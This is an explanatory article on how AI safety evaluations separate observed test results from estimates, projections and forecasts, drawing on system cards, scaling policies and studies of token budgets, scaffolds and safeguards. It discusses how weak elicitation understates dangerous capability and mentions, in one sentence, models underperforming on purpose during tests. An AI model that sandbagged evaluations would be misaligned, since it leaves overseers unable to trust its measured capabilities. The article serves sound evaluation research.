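# Separating measurements of present AI capability from projections in safety evaluations and reports

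## What a safety evaluation report claims

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence system can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The companies that build the most capable models run most of these tests themselves. They publish long reports and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Much of the content is measurement, such as a named model's score on a particular set of tasks. But the same reports, often in the same sentence, also contain statements about what the model could do with more skilled users or after an upgrade, and what the models of the coming years will do. No test has measured those things, and statements about them require different evidence and go out of date at different rates than the measurements.

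### From a trained network to a usable system

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text from an enormous body of examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two Claude models of September 2026, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold to certain values, or work through a long task as an agent. Gains in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to the international expert assessment covered in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

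Developers save snapshots of the model during training and often keep a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers prefer that version because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, runs the code it writes, returns the results, stores notes and lets it try again. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts an old example of how much the scaffold can matter. On a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

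Developers add safeguards on top of the model, including classifiers (separate programs that screen exchanges and block dangerous ones) and rules about who gets access. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same network with the same weights (the numbers set by training). Fable 5.1, the public product, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for vetted users. So the claim "the model will not help with this" can be true of Fable 5.1 and false of Mythos 5.1.

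### What a capability evaluation records

A capability evaluation gives a system tasks and scores its output to find out what the system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into parts. Testers should identify the system by name and version, and state whether it is a fine-tuned variant. They should also report the background conditions: how they accessed the model, which settings and tools it had, and how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it could use, since the token limit can change scores considerably. The other parts are the prompts, the criteria for a good answer and the metric that turns answers into a number. All these conditions together are called the protocol. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the model to perform as well as it can.

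Small changes in a test's protocol can change which model scores higher. On the older implementation of one of Anthropic's biology tests, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software to suit the settings of newer models, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which seems right for gaps this small, but anyone who had used the first scores to claim that Opus 5 knows more virology than Mythos 5 would have had to retract the claim after the update.

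Carro and colleagues separate capability evaluations from studies that measure how a deployed system affects people. Safety reports separate the two less strictly. For example, Anthropic's evidence on capability includes "uplift trials", which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

### System cards, risk reports and thresholds

A system card accompanies a model's release and sets out the model's test results, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and assesses security controls and safeguards along with the models. Anthropic published the first risk report under its current policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a new one every three to six months. Each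 report describes the state of things on a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. The coverage date of the August 2026 report is July 15.

Both kinds of document refer to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. For a model at that level, the policy calls for classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways round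 the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model's weights.

Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes judgement, based on measurements and much else. Anthropic states in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide. It wrote on its policy page that ruling out one threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

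The September 2026 system card is a good example of a report that combines measurements, an estimate and a decision. On two long tasks that test planning in virology, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable ability. On the image-based virology questions it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. On a third test, which concerns evading the screening that DNA suppliers carry out, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Several such scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered them, although a line in the card's summary of findings reads as if every evaluation had used the final snapshot. In the detailed discussion, Anthropic concludes from these results that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons, and says it will conservatively treat the model as if it had. In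 the executive summary, Anthropic writes more firmly that the model "has" the capability, a judgement it holds "with some uncertainty". The scores are measurements, "may cross" is an estimate, and treating the model as over the threshold is a decision about safeguards, which Anthropic could make without settling whether the model has the capability.

### Four kinds of claim

Statements about capability in these documents fall into four kinds.

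| Claim | Which system | Which date | Which conditions | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | The exact version that testers ran | The day of the test | The protocol of that test | An error in the record, such as a wrong version or a miscounted score |
| Estimate of present capability | The existing model, in any scaffold that people can build today | The date of the estimate | Methods and resources available on that date | For "cannot", one clear success with those methods; for "can", repeated failure by skilled teams, which is weaker evidence |
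| Projection | The model after a named change, or a later system under stated assumptions | After the change, or a stated later date | The assumptions, spelled out | The assumptions hold and the predicted result does not follow |
| Forecast | Whatever systems exist by the deadline, including ones nobody has built | A stated deadline | None, beyond a definition of the event | A run of outcomes that does not fit the stated probabilities |

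An observed result records what happened in a particular test. That record remains true even if a second team repeats the test a month later and gets a different number. Problems arise when someone uses the result to describe the model in general.

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on its present capability. They argue that tests cannot supply an upper bound, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached the best the model can do. A better prompt or scaffold may turn a failure into a success. Most safety claims are that a model cannot do something, so they depend on an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that their argument is weaker when the worry is misuse by people, because then only the abilities that people can draw out of the model matter. Evaluators who are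 better at this than any likely attacker could in principle give real assurance, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that present evaluations meet that standard. It is surely easier to meet against amateurs than against a state, but an amateur can also download a scaffold that an expert has written.

High scores cause a different problem, because a test can't measure improvement once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed an unreleased model called "Model 2". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. The test results were as reliable as before, but Anthropic could no longer use them to measure progress.

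### One sentence, four readings

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was "not yet at the level" of helping well-resourced groups develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and that it could not give novices enough assistance to do so. The claim about novices describes present capability. "Not yet" hints at a forecast but comes with no date or probability.

Suppose the invented sentence rests on one trial, also invented. On March 1, evaluators recruit 60 people without laboratory training and give them a harmless task that shares its hardest steps with the dangerous one. Thirty have eight hours with the model and a web browser, and the other thirty have only the browser. Nine in the first group finish the task, and eight in the second. Before the trial, the evaluators defined "meaningful help" as a rise of at least 20 percentage points in the share who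 finish.

Written as an observed result, the sentence should read: "On March 1, under this protocol, 30% finished with the model and 27% without it, and the trial detected no meaningful help." The data support this unless the evaluators loaded the wrong version of the model or people in the control group secretly used it. With groups this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 points in favour of the browser to 26 points in favour of the model. A true benefit of 20 points from the model would fit the data, so the evaluators can say that the trial detected no meaningful help, but not that there was none.

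If the sentence is about present capability instead, it covers the same model with every prompt, tool and scaffold that a novice could get today, and with forty hours as well as eight. One good trial that found a 30-point rise with a better scaffold would refute it. The March trial tested only one arrangement. How far it supports the wider claim depends on two things that the figures of nine and eight don't measure: how hard the evaluators worked to find a good arrangement, and how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

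An example of a projection is that novices will still gain less than 20 points if someone post-trains this model on laboratory protocols and adds a tool that checks photographs of the user's work. Because that system does not exist, the trial did not test it and provides at most a starting level for the projection. Other evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the effects of similar changes on similar models. The projection remains untested until someone builds the system and repeats the trial, which could refute it.

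Read as a forecast, the claim is that there is a 90% probability that no publicly available model will raise novices' success by 20 points in a trial of this design by the end of next year. Supporting it would require knowledge of trends across models, developers' release plans and the record of earlier forecasts. A trial of one model with sixty people in March has little bearing on it.

Some of the four readings can also be true while others are false. The trial may have found nothing, even though a better scaffold that was already public would have changed the result. Or the model may be harmless today under any scaffold, but its successor may be dangerous by the autumn.

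### Projection and forecast

A projection describes what will happen if some condition holds, though people often use the word as a synonym for "forecast". A forecast is unconditional, so a forecaster also has to say how likely the condition is and what will happen if it fails.

Suppose an analyst projects that if a developer releases a model specially trained on laboratory protocols, there is a 60% chance that it will give novices meaningful help. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer will release one by the end of next year, and a 5% chance that meaningful help will arrive by some other route if none does. Her forecast of meaningful help by that date is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, or about 22%. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but puts the chance of release at 90% would forecast about 55%. They agree on the projection but disagree about developers' plans.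 More trials of the present model would do little to settle that disagreement. Quoting the 60% without its condition turns the projection into a forecast that neither of them holds.

Developers have tried to predict what future models will be able to do by testing present ones for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones and so give warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown that the precursors must come first. One improvement in training could produce both at once, or the gap between them could be shorter than the interval between tests. They conclude that evaluations cannot reliably predict which abilities a future model will have. This is a strong reason to distrust a flat statement that the next model will be safe, but a weaker objection to a forecast that gives a wide range and makes clear how little is known.

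Choosing safeguards requires both measurements and projections. A measurement describes the model on the day of the test, but the safeguards have to hold for as long as people use the model, and in that time they will find better ways to use it. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer who starts only when a test comes back positive may start too late. Projections without measurements have no starting level and nothing to correct them, and a cautious person can always imagine an upgrade that makes a model dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this situation the "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Caution can also interfere with everyday use. When Fable 5.1 turned out to be stronger at cybersecurity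 than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers and accepted that they would go on blocking some harmless requests.

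## Test scores and what a model can do now

A test score can be well below a model's present capability, because the same model could do better today with more computing time, better tools or more attempts. In 2026 several researchers measured how much scores change when only the test protocol changes.

### What "can" means

Philosophers have argued for over a century about what makes it true that a person can do something she isn't currently doing. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), apply this work to language models. They start with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single verdict is weak evidence either way, since he may have guessed correctly or made a mistake because the light was bad. Even a perfect record is misleading if he has seen every vase before and remembers the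 labels.

A test score can misrepresent what a model can do. A program that picks words at random will very occasionally produce a correct answer by chance, and a poor prompt can hide an ability the model has. A model may also have memorised the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of questions about cause and effect, so a good score on that set would be poor evidence of causal reasoning.

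One proposal is that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries". These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and normally the scaffold. A model "tries" to do X, in a sense that implies nothing about intentions, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Testers can check this by altering the input. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model instructed to answer 57 to everything also gets the original sum right, but its answer doesn't change when 23 becomes 24.

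To evaluate a capability in this way, testers run many tasks under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and calculate the success rate among the rest. A refusal therefore doesn't count as a failure. Suppose a model declines 95 of 100 dangerous requests and answers the other five correctly. Its score across all 100 requests is 5%, but it succeeded every time it tried. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts so few tasks, and five attempts are too few to support a conclusion, but 5% would still be a very poor estimate of what the model can do.

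"Some background conditions" covers a great deal, including prompts that nobody will discover for ten years. An estimate of present capability has to leave those out. It also has to say who is using the model, because a government can afford conditions that a student cannot. That gives the following definition:

*A model has the present capability to do X, for a stated group of users, if those users could today assemble prompts, tools, a scaffold and a computing budget with which the model would attempt X and succeed at a stated rate.*

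An evaluator who writes only "the model cannot do X" has left out the users and the rate. The requirement that the model attempt X deals with a case that Harding and Sharadin find awkward. They imagine safety training so effective that no prompt gets the model to try a harmful task. The model might still succeed if it tried, although most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Under the definition above, users who can only send prompts to such a model do not have the capability, but thieves who copy the weights and retrain them may well have it.

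### Three borderline cases

If a model fails a task with a budget of one million tokens but reliably completes it with a hundred million, Harding and Sharadin would say the model can do the task, because the budget is a background condition. Whether a particular group of users has the capability depends on the price. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists one published test with runs of 10 million to 100 million tokens and a cost limit of about $80. A hobbyist can afford the larger budget at that price, so "the model cannot do this" is false for nearly everybody. If the same run cost $8 million, the claim would be true for hobbyists, though still false for governments, which could pay for the run.

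A model that completes a task once in fifty attempts has a 2% success rate, which nobody would call reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of solving it on a fixed computing budget exceeds a threshold, which is meant to separate stable ability from "lucky guesses". But users can make more attempts. If the attempts are independent, 149 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95. A person breaking into a computer can run them overnight and will know when one has worked. A simple program that repeats the attempt until it succeeds turns the unreliable model into a reliable system, and anyone can write that program today. A person who needs a month in a laboratory to test a set of instructions can't do the same, so for that person the model lacks the capability, at least at any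 useful rate.

Fifty attempts are also too few to measure such a low rate precisely. One success in fifty is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% (95% confidence interval). A user would need 27 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success at the top of that range, and about 5,900 at the bottom. Harding and Sharadin add that the right threshold depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, a single success in any situation may be cause for concern.

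Suppose a model fails a task with the evaluators' scaffold but succeeds with one that a software company already sells. When a scaffold links many calls to a model in complex ways, Harding and Sharadin think it is reasonable to treat the combination as a new model. On that view, the original model might lack an ability that the combination has. Whether the combination counts as a new model matters little for safety, because anyone can buy the scaffold. A claim about present capability therefore has to cover that scaffold, though not one that nobody has built yet.

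### Larger budgets

The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. Its main experiment used six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six ran in the same scaffold, ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

The institute took tests from five benchmarks. TerminalBench tests work on a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, HealthBench contains medical conversations, of which the institute used the hard subset, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines. The institute also added results it already had from two cybersecurity tests. The first is a set of 71 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which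 the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Ten models had taken the puzzles and five had taken the network attack, which brought the total to twelve models.

In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model wrote. This technique, called context compaction, lets a run continue past the amount of text a model can read at once. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

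Each model attempted each task ten times, five in each of two feedback conditions. In one condition, the model received the same neutral reply after every submission. In the other, which McFadyen and colleagues call "oracle" feedback, it learned whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

The table shows the average gain across models when the budget rises from the largest that published evaluations typically use to the largest that the institute tested, with both feedback conditions pooled. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own points scale.

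| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
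| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spreads are almost as large as the gains, so the averages are at best a rough guide to how much any one model would gain. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because the institute had only twelve problems, each worth more than eight points.

The gains are also hard to compare because the token budgets grew by such different factors. HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro both gained 0.3 points, but HealthBench used 625 times as many tokens to do it, while SWE-Bench Pro used less than twice as many. Per tenfold increase in tokens, FrontierMath gained about 12 points, TerminalBench 9, Humanity's Last Exam 6, SWE-Bench Pro 1 and HealthBench 0.1. TerminalBench's gain in the table is small mostly because its budget grew so little.

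### Growth at the budget cap

If a score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the test has found only part of what the model can do under that protocol. To measure how fast it is climbing, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap, y(cap), with the score at half the cap:

growth at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] ÷ log₁₀(2)

Going from half the token cap to the full cap doubles the tokens, which on a log scale is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, of a tenfold increase. Dividing the gain from that doubling by 0.301 therefore gives the gain per tenfold increase. Suppose a model has solved 60% of tasks after 5 million tokens and 63% at a cap of 10 million. At the cap, it is gaining 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 percentage points, per tenfold increase. If that pace continued, the model would solve about 73% at 100 million tokens. That figure is a projection because nobody has run the test with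 that many tokens, and the observed result is still 63%.

McFadyen and colleagues say a score has levelled off if it grows by less than 1 point per tenfold increase, which means less than 0.3 points in the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is one or two runs out of 500. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per model and condition, a single late success adds 1.7 points, which gives a growth rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. Chance can therefore determine whether a model's score counts as levelled off, so evaluators should look at the whole curve before they call it flat.

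By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag puzzles at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. Two of the five models levelled off on the simulated network attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have reached the limit of its ability after few steps, while Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

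Newer models usually made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analyzed, solved such tasks more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year may miss much of the improvement, because some of it appears only in long runs.

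### Repeated answers and feedback

Letting the models submit again raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 14.4 points, while doubling the token budget had added only 0.3. So a model that doesn't benefit from more tokens may still benefit from another try.

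Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they did not. Real users often can't provide that feedback, since a scientist with an open question has no answer key. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic when the work can be checked outside the model, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof. Much of hacking can be checked this way, since an attack either gains access or fails. Advice on growing a dangerous organism is mostly harder to check, because doing so requires a slow and expensive experiment.

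Even the condition without feedback was generous, because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct. A user with twelve different answers would still have to pick the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores stayed the same on SWE-Bench Pro because the models kept a correct repair once they had it. A small pilot suggested that a language model could pick the best answer often enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

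They also split the same total budget into ten short, separate runs and counted a success if any run succeeded. This raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Hard mathematics seems to need one long effort more than many short ones. The newest models gained least from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

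Published evaluations often leave out test conditions that a reader needs to interpret the scores. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including system cards, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget, 46% omitted how many submissions a model could make, and 56% omitted the number of runs per task.

They recommend that evaluators report scores across a range of budgets. The upper end of the range shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and the lower end shows what almost anyone could. Evaluators should also state the rules on submissions, feedback and parallel runs, and justify them by the kind of user they have in mind. To compare generations of models, evaluators should use equal budgets within a large shared range and, where possible, say whether a newer model solves new tasks, solves old ones more reliably or only uses fewer tokens. These recommendations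 would make evaluations more expensive. A cheaper compromise might be to measure a full curve for a sample of tasks, use a single budget for the rest, and report with every score how fast it was still rising at the cap.

All of these results come from one scaffold and simple methods, so McFadyen and colleagues regard them as a conservative lower bound.

### Changing the scaffold

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered hypotheses and ran the same five models on the same tasks in three different scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark of general office-style tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

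The choice of scaffold made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that crashed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's servers. If the crashed runs count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffold shrinks from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, varied by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. For three Claude models, ordered from weakest to strongest, the gaps were 25, 13 and 3 points on the easier tasks, as predicted, but 26, 22 and 28 points on the harder tasks.

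The 28-point figure combines the effect of the scaffold's structure with the effect of its tools, because the ReAct scaffold came with a different web browser and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and one comparison between them gives cleaner evidence that structure matters on its own. On the easier tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, scored only 23% when it had to plan everything first, clearly worse than with either of the other scaffolds. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so even the best scores probably understate what the models could do.

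Scaffolding may not affect tests of how a model behaves in the same way as tests of what it can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across about 60,000 scored answers, ReAct and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points compared with plain prompting. A third scaffold, which splits a question into parts and sends each to a separate copy of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually left the copies without the answer options.

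In a separate experiment, Gringras found that replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the change can't be attributed to question format alone.

Scaffolds probably mattered less here than on GAIA because a model can answer most of these questions in a single reply, without tools. The average effects were small, but they varied widely between models. With the question-splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for the scaffold to a model nobody has tested with it.

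### Which version the testers ran

Developers may give evaluators an early checkpoint (a snapshot from training) and release a later one under the same name. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so by their standard two checkpoints are two models. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview and used the older one in its first published evaluation. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was later the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anyone who quoted the first evaluation as a description of "Mythos Preview" would have underestimated the newer checkpoint.

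Outside researchers can't always tell which version of a model they are testing. Starace could identify a fixed snapshot for four of the five models, but Google offered Gemini 3.1 Pro only under a preview label. A developer that tests an early checkpoint can support its claims about the released model by repeating a few of the tests on it. If the scores match, the earlier results probably carry over; otherwise, the developer needs to rerun the remaining tests.

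Safeguards can change results more than further training does. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model before safeguards, which should answer every request it can, from the version customers use, which has trained refusals and filters. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may never have existed. In that case, they have to make a helpful-only version for testing.

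Testing a model before safeguards are added estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, for instance after stealing the weights. A test with safeguards in place measures how well they hold against the attacks the testers tried. Because people keep finding new ways around refusals, Bowen and colleagues treat the result of this second test as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause.

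Bowen and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 and GPT-4o, and both correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote some of the questions as open requests for help, GPT-4o complied with about half, and o1 with 10% to 15%. A test of refusals alone would have made o1 look far less knowledgeable than GPT-4o. The demonstration was small, with 39 open requests. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they relied on the fact that models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions.

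Different combinations of the two results support different decisions. If a model lacks a dangerous capability even without safeguards, and the version with safeguards still complies with dangerous requests, the model may be safe to release now, but the developer must improve the safeguards before building a stronger one. If the model has the capability and the version with safeguards reliably refuses, Bowen and colleagues think customers may be able to use it safely through the developer's servers, but publishing the weights would be unsafe. In early 2025, they found that companies rarely reported both results. OpenAI had done so for o1, Google had reported only on models with safeguards, and Anthropic had reported mainly on a "low-refusal" version.

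Harding and Sharadin's account explains why both results can be correct. Safety training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries. If a product had a perfect filter, the product would lack the ability, but the model inside it would still have it. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, but add that if a little fine-tuning brings out an ability, the original model probably had it already.

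### When a low score means inability

Evaluators need to look at the individual failures before treating a low score as evidence about the model. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists causes of failure unrelated to ability, including ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer. It defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar tasks, so a single failure is an observation and "not a diagnosis". Evaluators should also record refusals, crashes and runs that hit the token limit in separate columns. If most failures have these causes, the low score reflects the test protocol.

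The remaining failures are genuine attempts, and the curve of score against token budget helps interpret them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early on the simulated network attack, which is fairly good evidence that it could not complete the attack in that scaffold. A low score on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens would be much weaker evidence of inability, because every model was still improving there. But a flat curve shows only that spending more tokens in the same way doesn't help. HealthBench had the flattest curves in the institute's study, yet when McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer above the median score as a success, ten short runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. Evaluators therefore need to try several runs and at least one other good scaffold before they conclude that a model has reached its limit.

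The number of attempts in a test limits how strong a conclusion it can support. If a model fails a task fifty times out of fifty, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%. That may be low enough to rule out useful help to a person who can make only one attempt at a laboratory procedure, but it is far too high to rule out help to a hacker who can make a thousand attempts and check each one automatically.

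A low score is good evidence that a model can't do a task if the evaluators tested the right version without refusals, gave it at least the budget, tools and feedback that the relevant users could provide, and saw it fail repeatedly after further effort had stopped helping. This assumes that the model was not underperforming on purpose, which needs separate tests. If the evaluators used one scaffold and one small budget, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability, and they should report it as one.

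## Gains from later scaffolding and training

A model that fails a well-run test today may pass it in six months without any new pretraining, because people keep building scaffolds and inventing training methods. A claim about what the model could do once someone modifies it is a projection, even though the model already exists. The evidence for such a claim comes mostly from gains researchers have measured on other models, and partly from facts about who will be able to make the changes.

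### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure such gains in 2024. It put together 195 tasks of 12 types, including programming puzzles, server repairs, rough numerical estimates, and selections from GAIA and from a set of hard science questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, enough for scores to level off.

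METR compared GPT-4's success rates under different post-training and scaffolding, keeping the pretrained network the same. With pretraining alone and a basic scaffold that could run commands and Python code, GPT-4 had a success rate of 5% (± 2 points). The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, reached 30% (± 6) in the same scaffold. METR then switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing, file editing and images, and trained a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. With these changes, GPT-4 reached 38% (± 6).

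OpenAI's post-training added 25 points, about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold, so a test of the pretrained network alone would have badly underestimated the model. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained version, and better prompts might have closed part of the gap. The result also doesn't show that an outsider without OpenAI's full access to the weights could add as much, or that OpenAI could do so again.

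The 8-point gain from METR's own work was not statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent gives a rough 95% interval from about zero to 16 points. METR took the result as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. However, METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface and left out some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations, so others with more access might have gained more. On the other hand, METR had kept some types of task only after seeing an agent succeed at them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

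### Compute-equivalent gain

METR's points apply to METR's tasks, and ten points on one benchmark may represent more progress than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement without the new technique. In principle, researchers calculate it as follows:

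1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score, p.
2. Add the technique and measure the new score, p\*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other papers rather than running experiments, which often allowed only a lower bound. A small version of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, solved 7.5% of a set of problems with several added techniques. A larger version without them, trained with about six times as much compute, solved 6.7%. The techniques therefore helped at least as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. In other cases they had to interpolate. On a mathematics benchmark, 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of checking solutions raised it by 8. If scores rise in proportion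 to the logarithm of compute, the checking method helped as much as increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Cost per use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | 1 |
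| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold with memory and search | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1 |
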